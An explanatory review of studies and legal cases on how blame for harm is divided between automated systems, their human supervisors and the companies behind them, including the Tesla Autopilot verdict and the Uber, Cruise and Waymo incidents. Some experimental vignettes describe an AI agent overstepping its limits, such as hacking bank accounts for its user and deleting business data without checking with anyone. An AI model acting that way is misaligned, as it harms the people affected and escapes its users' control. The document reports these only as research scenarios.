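In many cars on the road, a person is still supposed to supervise the software. Suppose that in the child story a computer steers while a person watches, and neither reacts in time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested similar stories, all ending in a pedestrian's death. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine.

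In some stories the main driver was on a safe course, and the second driver wrongly intervened and killed the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who made the error, and it made little difference whether that driver was the person or the machine.

In other stories the main driver was about to hit the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. Participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine on a 100-point scale that combined blame with causal responsibility. The gap was almost the same in the first study, with 786 participants, and in the second, with 382 participants who judged shared control. The gap came from leniency towards the machine. A machine that was the main driver was rated 68 when the second driver was also a machine, but 57 when the second driver was a person. Three further studies found smaller gaps in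 the same direction, of about 3 to 11 points.

Awad and colleagues concluded that the public could react too weakly to faulty automation in cars that share control with a human driver, whereas the usual worry is that people will react too strongly. A company may even benefit from keeping a person in the driver's seat, because that person will take some of the blame for its software's mistakes.

The person supervising a machine may be blamed even without a realistic chance to prevent the crash. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found in four experiments that people assigned more responsibility to a human who could in theory take control, even when the human had no time to do so. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* explains that taking control is often unrealistic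 because people are bad at staying alert while they supervise automation, and a driver whose mind has wandered needs time to understand the situation again. In the terms of the path model, observers seem to overestimate the supervisor's capacity to prevent the harm.

Supervision may be essential to this effect. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied people and machines that acted independently of each other in driving, medicine and war. In three studies with 628 people, participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was human. Blaming one agent more also led them to blame the other less.

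Office work can produce the same shift of responsibility towards people. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) had participants read about two-member teams that processed bank loans and made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The cause was unclear. Some read about a person working with an AI system, and others about two people doing the same job. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants in total, they held the person more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points out of 100 (d from 0.24 to 0.71).

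In some of the studies, participants imagined themselves as the human member of the team and accepted more responsibility when they worked with an AI, even though people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy, meaning that people think an AI is less free to act differently. Participants' beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the result.

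Autonomy also matters when a user gives an AI agent a task. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. They varied who had made the decisions:

| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the AI (0 to 100) | Blame for the user (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
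| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money, with no method given | 74 | 50 |
| Neither, since the AI chose both the goal and the method | 73 | 49 |

Blame moved from the user to the AI once the AI chose the method, but it did not move any further when the AI also chose the goal. These figures do not compare a person and a machine in the same role. Carro and Lagnado made that comparison by swapping the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and the person did the hacking. Participants judged the person more harshly than they had judged an AI for the same action.

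### Blame for the company

A self-driving car has no money or career to lose, so blame for the car is only part of the reaction. Stojilović and colleagues also asked about the organisations and people behind each driver. Participants gave the self-driving car's company 68.4 points out of 100 and the human taxi driver's company 34.8. The effect size for this difference (d = 1.05) was more than six times that for the initial gap between the car and the driver. Participants gave the car's programmer 70.9 and its manufacturer 65.7, compared with 21.1 for the taxi driver's instructor.

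Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one without blaming another less. After seeing all the evidence, they blamed the self-driving car and the taxi driver equally, but they still blamed several businesses heavily for the self-driving car's crash. Comparing only the two drivers would have missed most of the asymmetry. Participants also blamed the victim slightly more after a crash with a self-driving car (26.3) than after one with a taxi driver (20.9).

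McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found a similar shift in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, which covers cars and robot soldiers. As the human driver or soldier became less involved in the harm, people redirected blame towards manufacturers and technology executives. Carro and Lagnado got a different result when they added the AI's developer to their story. Participants saw the developer as an important cause and assigned a smaller causal role to the user, but not to the AI.

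The hiring studies by Bigman and colleagues are an exception, since people there held a company less responsible when it discriminated through an algorithm. This may be because an employer whose manager is sexist can seem to tolerate sexism, whereas an employer with a biased algorithm may seem only to have bought a bad tool. In a crash, the reason to blame a company is that it made the faulty product or put it on the road. None of these experiments directly compared hiring discrimination with crashes.

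### Limits of the experiments

All of these studies asked people about invented events. Participants had no friend who was hurt, had seen no video of the crash and had no reason to distrust what they read.

Franklin and colleagues argue that the small differences they found would be larger outside the experiment. If slightly more journalists and neighbours blame the machine, their articles and conversations could persuade others to blame it too. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The results of Stojilović and colleagues suggest that detailed information can also remove a difference in blame.

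Most participants came from online recruitment services, which do not supply representative samples. In the first Cardiff experiment, 73% were women, the average age was 31, and a third had no full driving licence. Students made up 37% of participants in the study by Stojilović and colleagues. Franklin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were not fully representative and that larger ones would have been more conclusive.

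Most participants probably had little experience with driverless cars, which were rare or absent in most of the countries where these studies recruited. Experience could change their judgments. In an earlier field experiment by Liu and colleagues, described by the Society for Risk Analysis, 300 people rode in a partly automated car, and their trust rose and their negative feelings declined. Nobody has shown whether they would also have blamed such a car less after a crash.

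Finally, people may mean different things when they "blame" a person and a car. A rating of 64 for a car could reflect moral anger, a belief that its software is defective, or a belief that someone responsible for the car should answer for the harm. These would lead to different public demands, but a single scale from 0 to 100 does not distinguish them.

### The direction of the asymmetry

| Condition | Who receives the harsher judgment | Source |
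|---|---|---|
| Sudden crash that causes damage or injury | Machine, by a small margin | Zhang and colleagues |
| Driving mistake in a complex or novel situation | Machine, by a small margin | Franklin and colleagues |
| Near miss | Neither, or the person | Zhang and colleagues |
| Crash that earlier clues made easier to foresee | Person, by a small margin | Zhang and colleagues |
| Crash with few details available | Machine, by a small margin | Stojilović and colleagues |
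| The same crash after detailed evidence | Neither | Stojilović and colleagues |
| Illegal manoeuvre | Machine | Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues |
| Person and machine share control of a car and both err | Person | Awad and colleagues |
| Person and machine act independently | Whichever broke a norm | Meier and colleagues |
| Unclear mistake by a two-member office team | Person, who is held more responsible beside an AI than beside another person | Nyilasy and colleagues |
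| Discrimination in hiring, measured by outrage | Person | Bigman and colleagues |
| Discrimination in hiring, measured by perceived sexism | Person in one set of studies, machine in another | Bigman and colleagues; Surdel and colleagues |
| Company behind the driver in a crash | Company behind the machine, by a large margin | Stojilović and colleagues |

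## Judges and juries deciding cases about machine harm

American judges and juries often divide the fault for an accident into percentages and use those percentages to calculate damages. A few extra points of blame can therefore decide whether an injured person gets any money, whereas in the experiments on blame they had no consequences for anyone. Few verdicts about self-driving machines exist, so most of the evidence still comes from invented cases, although real judges decided them in one study.

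### Experiments with trial judges

In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) tested 967 judges from the United States and Canada, nearly all of them trial judges. The judges filled in a short survey at training conferences, before a talk whose title did not reveal the subject.

Participants read about a taxi company whose self-driving and human-driven cars have similar accident rates. Light flashes off a mirrored building, and one of the company's taxis hits a pedestrian. In one version the flash fools the driver's eyes, and in the other it fools the car's sensors.

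In the first experiment, 531 judges divided responsibility between the taxi company and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and had just glanced at her phone. On average, they assigned the company 52% of the responsibility when the car drove itself and 43% when a person drove. In the states where these judges worked, a plaintiff who is more at fault than the defendant gets nothing. The pedestrian would have won some compensation from 67% of the judges who read about the self-driving taxi and from 51% of those who read about the human driver.

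The size of the gap depended on which human was driving. Judges who read about a driver called Brad assigned the company an average of 39%, compared with 43% for DeShawn and 47% for Bonnie. The average for the self-driving car was clearly higher than those for Brad and DeShawn, but statistically indistinguishable from Bonnie's.

In the second experiment, 436 other judges decided how much the pedestrian should receive for pain and suffering. He was now in a crosswalk when he was hit, and the company had accepted full liability. He had suffered a concussion and still had a stiff neck and severe headaches two years later. The judges awarded an average of $330,000 if a self-driving taxi had hit him and $256,000 if a human driver had.

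The median award was $100,000 in both versions, so the typical judge did not treat the injury as more serious in the self-driving version. The difference came from the lowest and highest awards. Only 6% of judges awarded nothing in that version, compared with 13% in the other. Awards of at least a million dollars were also more common (13% against 9%), though that difference could be due to chance. An analysis that reduced the influence of the largest awards still found a reliable effect. More than a fifth of the judges gave no figure, and many wrote that they had too little information.

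Rachlinski and Wistrich conclude that the judges were biased, but they concede that the first result can be explained without bias. A person can cause an accident through a moment's inattention, whereas a self-driving car's mistake may result from engineers failing to test the car properly. A judge could reasonably consider the second worse. The damages are harder to defend, because fault was no longer in dispute and the injury was described in the same way. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that some judges may have imagined the self-driving car hitting at a higher speed, since human drivers often brake at the last moment, or may have let disapproval of the company raise an award that was meant only to compensate. The evidence of bias is therefore clearer for damages, although the effect is less consistent there.

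### Mock jurors and fault that an AI cannot bear

An AI system can't be a defendant, so a real verdict never records how much fault the jurors would have given it. In a study of 199 mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues tried to measure that share and see who receives it when the AI isn't an option. Each participant judged two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. They first divided the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again without the AI. Finally, they learned legal rules for turning fault into money and divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed who would owe what.

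In the first phase, 69 of the 190 people who passed a comprehension check on both stories (36%) blamed the AI. Participants blamed it more often in the two stories where the company had helped cause the harm (40% and 37% of answers) than in the two where it had not (16% and 10%). Some treated the AI as independent of the company. One participant gave the AI most of the blame because it had deleted data without checking with anyone, and gave the company none. How much of a mind participants saw in everyday AI systems was at most weakly related to whether they blamed the AI.

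Participants blamed the AI in 97 answers. When they had to reassign its share, they gave all or nearly all of it to the company in only about a quarter of those answers. In the other 71, they gave some of the blame to the user (31), the victim (23) or both (17).

The 73% figure mentioned earlier is based on the assumption that the company should bear all of the AI's fault. This would be right if courts treated an AI like an employee, because an employer answers for an employee's entire share. But American courts usually divide a bankrupt defendant's share among everyone else in proportion to their own shares. By that standard, the user or the victim received too large a share in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

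Neither figure measures whether people blame machines differently from humans, because no participant read a version in which a human assistant leaked the manuscript or deleted the data. Participants might have shifted some of a human assistant's blame to the victim too.

### How shifted blame cuts compensation

Three participants began with the same division of fault for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They disagreed about what to do with the AI's 15%. Suppose that the victim lost $100,000 and that the court simply deducts the victim's share:

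compensation = $100,000 × (1 − victim's share of the fault)

The last column of the table assumes that each defendant pays only for its own share.

| What the participant did with the AI's 15% | Victim | Company | User | Victim's compensation | Part the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave it all to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Enlarged the other shares in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 |
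| Moved it to the victim and user, with some of the company's share | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 |

The victim gets $15,000 less under the third participant's answer than under the first's. The loss is larger if the user has no money, because the victim can then collect only the company's part, which is $30,000 instead of $55,000.

In some states, a victim with half the fault gets nothing. Shifting five percentage points of blame from an AI to a victim who already has 45% would then reduce the compensation from $55,000 to zero. Under contributory negligence, all three victims in the table would get nothing.

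Jurors who knew these rules could protect a victim by adjusting their percentages, but few did. After learning a rule with such a threshold, participants moved the victim's share across it in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 for those who learned only gradual rules. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, just enough to restore compensation, and gave the same reasons as before. Real juries may do this more often. Nguyen and colleagues cite Best and Donohue, who found that juries were less likely to put a victim above 50% in states where this would bar compensation, though those states may differ in other ways.

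Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI carelessly. The victim could then collect the user's share of the damages from the company. This would help when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known real verdict concerns a car that its driver was supposed to supervise. On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

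Angulo and the family of Benavides argued that the car was defective because Tesla could have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads like that one, used a camera to check that they were paying attention, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane, but did none of these. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, replies that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that McGee had overridden the safety features by pressing the accelerator.

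In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami set the compensatory damages at $129 million and found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Reuters, 2025). Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. McGee was not a defendant and will not pay his share. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct instead of covering a loss.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal. Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cap the punitive damages at about $128 million, three times Tesla's share of the compensatory damages. The appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

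One $243 million award can't show that jurors judge machines more harshly than people, though it looks like hostility to machines. No jury heard the same case about an ordinary car, and if McGee had been driving one, nobody could have sued its maker over Autopilot.

More than four-fifths of the award against Tesla was punishment for what the jury thought the company had done. The jury weighed how Tesla had marketed Autopilot against how it performed. Before the trial, the court had noted a 2016 promotional video that told viewers the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The plaintiffs also hired an expert who recovered crash data that Tesla had repeatedly denied having, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Jurors might punish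 a maker of ladders or medicines just as severely for similar conduct.

The cases that reach a verdict are not a random sample. Tesla, for example, settled a suit over an Autopilot death in September 2026 (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A company's verdicts will make juries look too lenient if it settles the cases it expects to lose, but they could make juries look too harsh if it settles everything except a few cases in which the plaintiffs demand enormous sums.

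### Separating the machine from the company

A person who causes a crash is often the defendant, but when a self-driving car causes one, the defendant is usually a company. Jurors who seem to be reacting to the machine may therefore be reacting to the company.

Valerie Hans, a researcher who studies juries, found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Hans found no support for the idea that jurors make companies pay because the companies are rich. The jurors also did not automatically side with injured people, and they were suspicious of those who sued. In an earlier mock-jury experiment by Hans and Ermann, participants held a corporation liable for more parts of a claim than they did an individual who had done the same thing.

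A study would need at least four versions of one accident to separate the two effects. In this made-up example, the figures are the percentage of fault that jurors assign to the defendant:

| | Defendant is an individual | Defendant is a company |
|---|---|---|
| A person was driving | 40% | 50% |
| A machine was driving | 43% | 53% |

The gap between the two most familiar cases, a private driver (40%) and a robotaxi company (53%), is 13 points. Only 3 of those points come from the machine, and the other 10 come from the company. A researcher who compared only these two cases could not rule out that the machine accounted for all 13.

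Rachlinski and Wistrich made a taxi company the defendant in both the human-driven and self-driving versions of their case, so the company's wealth can't explain the 9-point gap they found. But in the human-driven version, the judges may still have been thinking about the driver, while the self-driving version gave them no such person to excuse or condemn. The judges were significantly more likely to put at least half the fault on the company when the driver was named Bonnie than when he was named Brad, and the name should not have mattered if they were judging only the company.

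For the individual defendant, the study needs a private owner whose self-driving car hits someone. All four versions of the case would have to mention the same insurance cover, so that jurors don't assume only the company can pay. The company's role is harder to hold constant. A taxi firm is liable for its driver's mistake as an employer, but it may be liable for a self-driving car because it wrote the software, or only because it bought the car. The study should test both possibilities. It should also have jurors deliberate in groups, since the mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study each decided alone.

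Contrary to the usual expectation, a company could face less blame for harm caused by its machines than for harm caused by its staff. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite research by Naquin and Kurtzberg in which people held an organisation less accountable for an accident when technology had failed than when its staff had made a mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where an automated system fails and the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it. The operator may be partly at fault, but receives more blame than their control over the system justifies.

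Nguyen and colleagues connect this idea to their results. In 48 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user, the person closest to the machine. The experiments on shared driving also support the idea, especially those in which people blamed a supervisor who had no time to react.

Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study by Liu, Du and Li about a crash much like the one in Tempe, after which Arizona prosecuted Uber's safety driver. In the study's crash, the automated system malfunctioned, the distracted driver failed to step in, and a pedestrian died. Only a bare majority of participants thought the driver should bear full legal responsibility, which Rachlinski and Wistrich take as reluctance to blame a person when a self-driving car is involved. But that majority still held the driver fully responsible even though the system had also failed.

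*Benavides* is a doubtful example of the crumple zone, because McGee was looking for his phone with his foot on the accelerator, and two-thirds of the fault may have been his fair share. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) described the verdict as a warning that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may not work with juries. The strategy still spared Tesla from paying about $86 million of the compensatory damages, because the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee, who was not a defendant. The verdict gave Angulo and Benavides's family nobody else to collect that money from.

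## What happened after incidents at Uber, Cruise and Waymo

Few machine-caused harms reach a jury, so regulators, prosecutors, investors and local politicians usually decide what happens to the company. Their decisions have varied widely. An Uber test car killed a woman in 2018, and Uber was testing on public roads again nine months later. A Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a woman in 2023, and General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis 14 months later. Since October 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, have killed a popular cat, driven past stopped school buses and struck a child, but Waymo has kept expanding.

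### Uber in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The software was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if it failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that looks for the causes of crashes but does not assign legal fault. Its account is in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

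1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. The software tracked her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had not programmed it to expect that a pedestrian might cross away from a crosswalk.
2. By the time the software calculated that a collision was imminent, hard braking could no longer prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in that situation, even to soften the impact, and relied on the safety driver instead.
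3. Volvo's own emergency braking could not help, because Uber had switched it off over concerns that its radar would interfere with Uber's.
4. Vasquez looked back at the road about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The car was travelling at 39 mph.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, added that she had looked at it for 34% of the trip and glanced at it 23 times in the last three minutes. She had completed the same route 73 times before. Landsberg called her inattention automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that nearly always works.

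Much of the report is about Uber, which had no safety division and no formal safety plan. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, partly so that it could run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its drivers but seldom checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. The contributing factors listed by the NTSB also included Herzberg's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

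Uber does not seem to have hidden anything important about the crash. The next day it stopped testing in every city, and the NTSB did not accuse it of withholding information in any of its 19 findings. Uber also gave investigators the results of a simulation in which its September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg.

Arizona suspended Uber's testing on March 26. Governor Doug Ducey had strongly supported self-driving cars and, earlier that month, had authorised tests with nobody at the wheel. In a letter to Uber quoted by Fortune (2018), he called the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first. According to The Express Tribune, he wrote that a video released by police was "disturbing and alarming". Polk (2019), a county attorney who reviewed the evidence, thought the video probably did not depict the events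 accurately and wanted an expert to establish what the driver could have seen. When police repeated the drive under the same lighting, an officer could see a person near the car's lane from 637 feet away.

Arizona's suspension of Uber's testing changed little at first because Uber had already stopped, and it applied only to Uber. The NTSB later criticised Arizona for still having no process for reviewing companies' safety plans before they begin testing.

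Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018 and resumed testing on December 20, with two employees in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Eleven months later its cars were still confined to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. Silicon Republic's *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (2020) reported that the deal valued the unit at $4 billion, down from $7.25 billion in 2019. Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and took a 26% stake. The 2019 valuation came a year after Herzberg's death, so the crash had not made the unit worthless to investors. The crash did reduce Uber's road testing, but nobody can say whether Uber would have kept the unit without it.

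Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Polk, who had taken the case because the local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, found no basis for criminal charges against the company. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Prosecutors said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone while she looked at a work messaging program, and that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car.

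Vasquez's case is a better example of Elish's moral crumple zone than *Benavides*, although she was clearly at fault. Elish asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly when the software fails. Vasquez did not have to, since the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. A better argument for leniency is that few people can stay attentive for hours while a machine drives. The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done little to prevent.

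### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Accounts of the Cruise crash mostly leave out the hit-and-run driver who started it. California still had not identified that driver when it suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash.

Cruise met officials from the California DMV the day after the crash. According to the department's suspension order, the video Cruise showed them ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath. The department learned about the dragging from another government agency and asked for the rest of the video, which arrived on October 13. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24.

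Cruise insisted that it had shown officials the whole video. In January 2024, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate reported that staff had tried to play the full video at meetings with regulators, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it, because they had decided to rely on the video. The lawyers blamed bad judgment and a hostile attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to deceive anyone. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, according to the agency's consent order.

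Officials and the company were therefore responding to two different failures, one by the car and one by the people who reported on it:

| Response | Date | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV suspends the driverless permits | October 2023 | Both unsafe driving and misrepresented safety information |
| Cruise recalls the software in 950 cars | November 2023 | The dragging |
| Chief executive resigns, and Cruise dismisses nine other executives | November and December 2023 | Mainly the handling of the crash |
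| Settlement with the pedestrian, roughly $10 million | By May 2024 | Her injuries |
| CPUC penalty of $112,500 | June 2024 | Withheld information |
| NHTSA penalty of $1.5 million | September 2024 | Incomplete crash reports |
| Criminal fine of $500,000, in an agreement with the Justice Department | November 2024 | A false report to NHTSA |

The three government penalties total about $2.1 million. All were for what Cruise reported or failed to report, and no agency fined it for dragging the pedestrian. The settlement that compensated her for the injury was about five times as large as the fines.

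The suspension was the most damaging official response, and it is harder to classify as a reaction to the harm or to the concealment. The DMV knew on October 3 that a Cruise car had hit a pedestrian, but it suspended the permits only three weeks later, after learning about the dragging. It found out about the dragging and Cruise's silence together, so the timing doesn't establish which one led to the suspension. A car that drives off with a person underneath is also much more alarming than one that fails to avoid someone thrown into its path. California might have suspended Cruise even if the company had disclosed everything on the first day, since Arizona suspended Uber without any finding of concealment.

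Cruise also had a poor reputation with officials before the crash. KQED (2025) lists traffic jams and blocked emergency vehicles among the problems that led up to the suspension. According to KQED's *Death, Robotaxis, and a Cat Named KitKat*, Cruise had a couple of hundred cars in San Francisco at the time and was bigger than Waymo.

Within days of the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless service across the country. In December 2023 it laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. It returned to a few cities in 2024 with safety drivers, but that December General Motors announced that it would stop paying for robotaxis and move the work to driver assistance in its own cars. General Motors gave commercial reasons: the time and money needed to expand, and growing competition. It had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, so $2.1 million in fines can't have been decisive. The year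 without driverless service probably mattered more, because Cruise earned almost nothing while Waymo expanded. But General Motors might have closed Cruise anyway because of the expense.

### Waymo and KitKat, October 2025

On the night of October 27, 2025, a Waymo car stopped to pick up passengers near Randa's Market in San Francisco's Mission District. KitKat, the shop's nine-year-old cat, sat down in front of one of its tyres. Witnesses told the local news site Mission Local that he stayed there for about seven seconds while a bystander crouched beside the car and tried to coax him out. He then moved further under the car, which drove off and ran over him.

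Waymo said the cat, KitKat, had darted under the car. Joe Eskenazi, Mission Local's managing editor, told KQED that this could be true but left out the seven seconds KitKat spent in front of the car. Waymo did not respond when Mission Local asked for its recording. It apologised four days after the death and promised a donation to an animal charity. The omission resembles Cruise's in a small way, but nobody has found that Waymo misled a regulator about KitKat.

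KQED notes that vehicles hit hundreds of animals in San Francisco every year. Another Waymo car had killed a small dog in June 2023, according to Axios' *Beloved Mission cat's death sparks call for local robotaxi oversight*, and a third fatally injured a dog a few weeks after KitKat died. Neither dog became a national symbol as KitKat did. Many in the neighbourhood knew KitKat as the "Mayor of 16th Street". Hours before the accident, an interviewer had asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death caused by a robot. She replied, "I think that society will", and the clip spread widely after KitKat died.

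Some of the concern went beyond KitKat's death. Eskenazi said that the cars have no sensors underneath, where dirt would soon cover them, and that the software does not keep track of an animal once it is out of sight. Cruise's car had also driven on with a person under it. Mike Zeidan, who owned the shop and looked after the cat, told KQED, "That could have been a child in front". If Eskenazi is right about the software, the death had signal value, but Waymo would have to release its data to settle the question.

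On November 4 Jackie Fielder, who represents the Mission on San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, introduced a resolution asking California to let each county vote on whether to allow robotaxis. Companies need the state's permission to operate them, but not a city's or county's. A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have given cities a say, but its supporters withdrew it after a committee tried to remove its main provisions. Critics of the bill had warned of conflicting rules in neighbouring towns. Fielder argued that county rules would cause less trouble, because California has hundreds of cities but only dozens of counties. Brad Templeton, a self-driving car consultant, thought even county rules could make the service impractical.

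The speakers at Fielder's rally included a Teamsters officer worried about drivers' jobs, a public transport advocate worried about a budget deficit, and a bar owner who objected that nobody had asked for residents' consent. Most of these complaints were older than the accident, but KitKat's death gave the speakers an audience. The resolution had no power over Waymo, since a supervisor can only ask the state to change the law. No official suspended the company, and it launched in Miami the following month with plans for ten more cities within a year.

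### Waymo and school buses, 2025 and 2026

Drivers in Texas, Georgia and most other US states must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop for such buses and then drive past them. Waymo explained the fault to the government in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars are designed to get out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August software release had changed how they predicted other road users' behavior, so the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the bus and should move on.

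Waymo noticed the first known case on September 22 through its own monitoring. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on October 17, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed a fix in every affected car between November 5 and 17.

The Austin school district, which had documented 19 violations, asked Waymo to stop driving while children were traveling to and from school. Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to the recall but not to suspend service. The recall, filed on December 10, covered 3,067 vehicles. Every car already had the new software, so the filing formally recorded the repair but did not change how the cars drove. Waymo reported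 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The violations continued on January 12, 2026, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children, and four other vehicles drove past the bus while the Waymo car waited. The car had sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant wrongly answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, and so did the car behind it.

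Six vehicles broke the law, and the federal investigation concerns the one that had stopped first. There are reasons for this apparent double standard. The assistant's mistake could affect any car that asks for help, and one software release had already changed how thousands of cars behaved around buses. NHTSA regulates vehicles and their equipment, while the police deal with drivers. The bus also had cameras to record anyone who ignored its stop arms.

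In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Austin had counted 19 violations before the recall and reported at least two more in January, so its total is higher than the 19 still given in press reports of the query. Those reports also listed six violations in Atlanta.

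St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo said it had received no school-bus citations since March. If that is because the cars improved, the query may end quietly. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it. The later incidents may also have several causes, since new software can't prevent a remote assistant from giving the wrong answer. These incidents weaken the argument that people can be more forgiving of machines because one repair reaches every copy.

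### The child in Santa Monica, January 2026

On January 23, 2026, a nine-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between two vehicles waiting in a queue. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way at 17 mph. It braked but hit her, then stopped almost at once, and a remote assistant called 911. The girl fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

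This incident was much closer than the others to the child stories in the experiments on blame. At 17 mph, the car was well below the 25 mph speed limit, although a 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet before the point of impact. It is fair to ask whether 17 mph was slow enough, because children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars were nearby, and a careful human driver might have slowed to a crawl.

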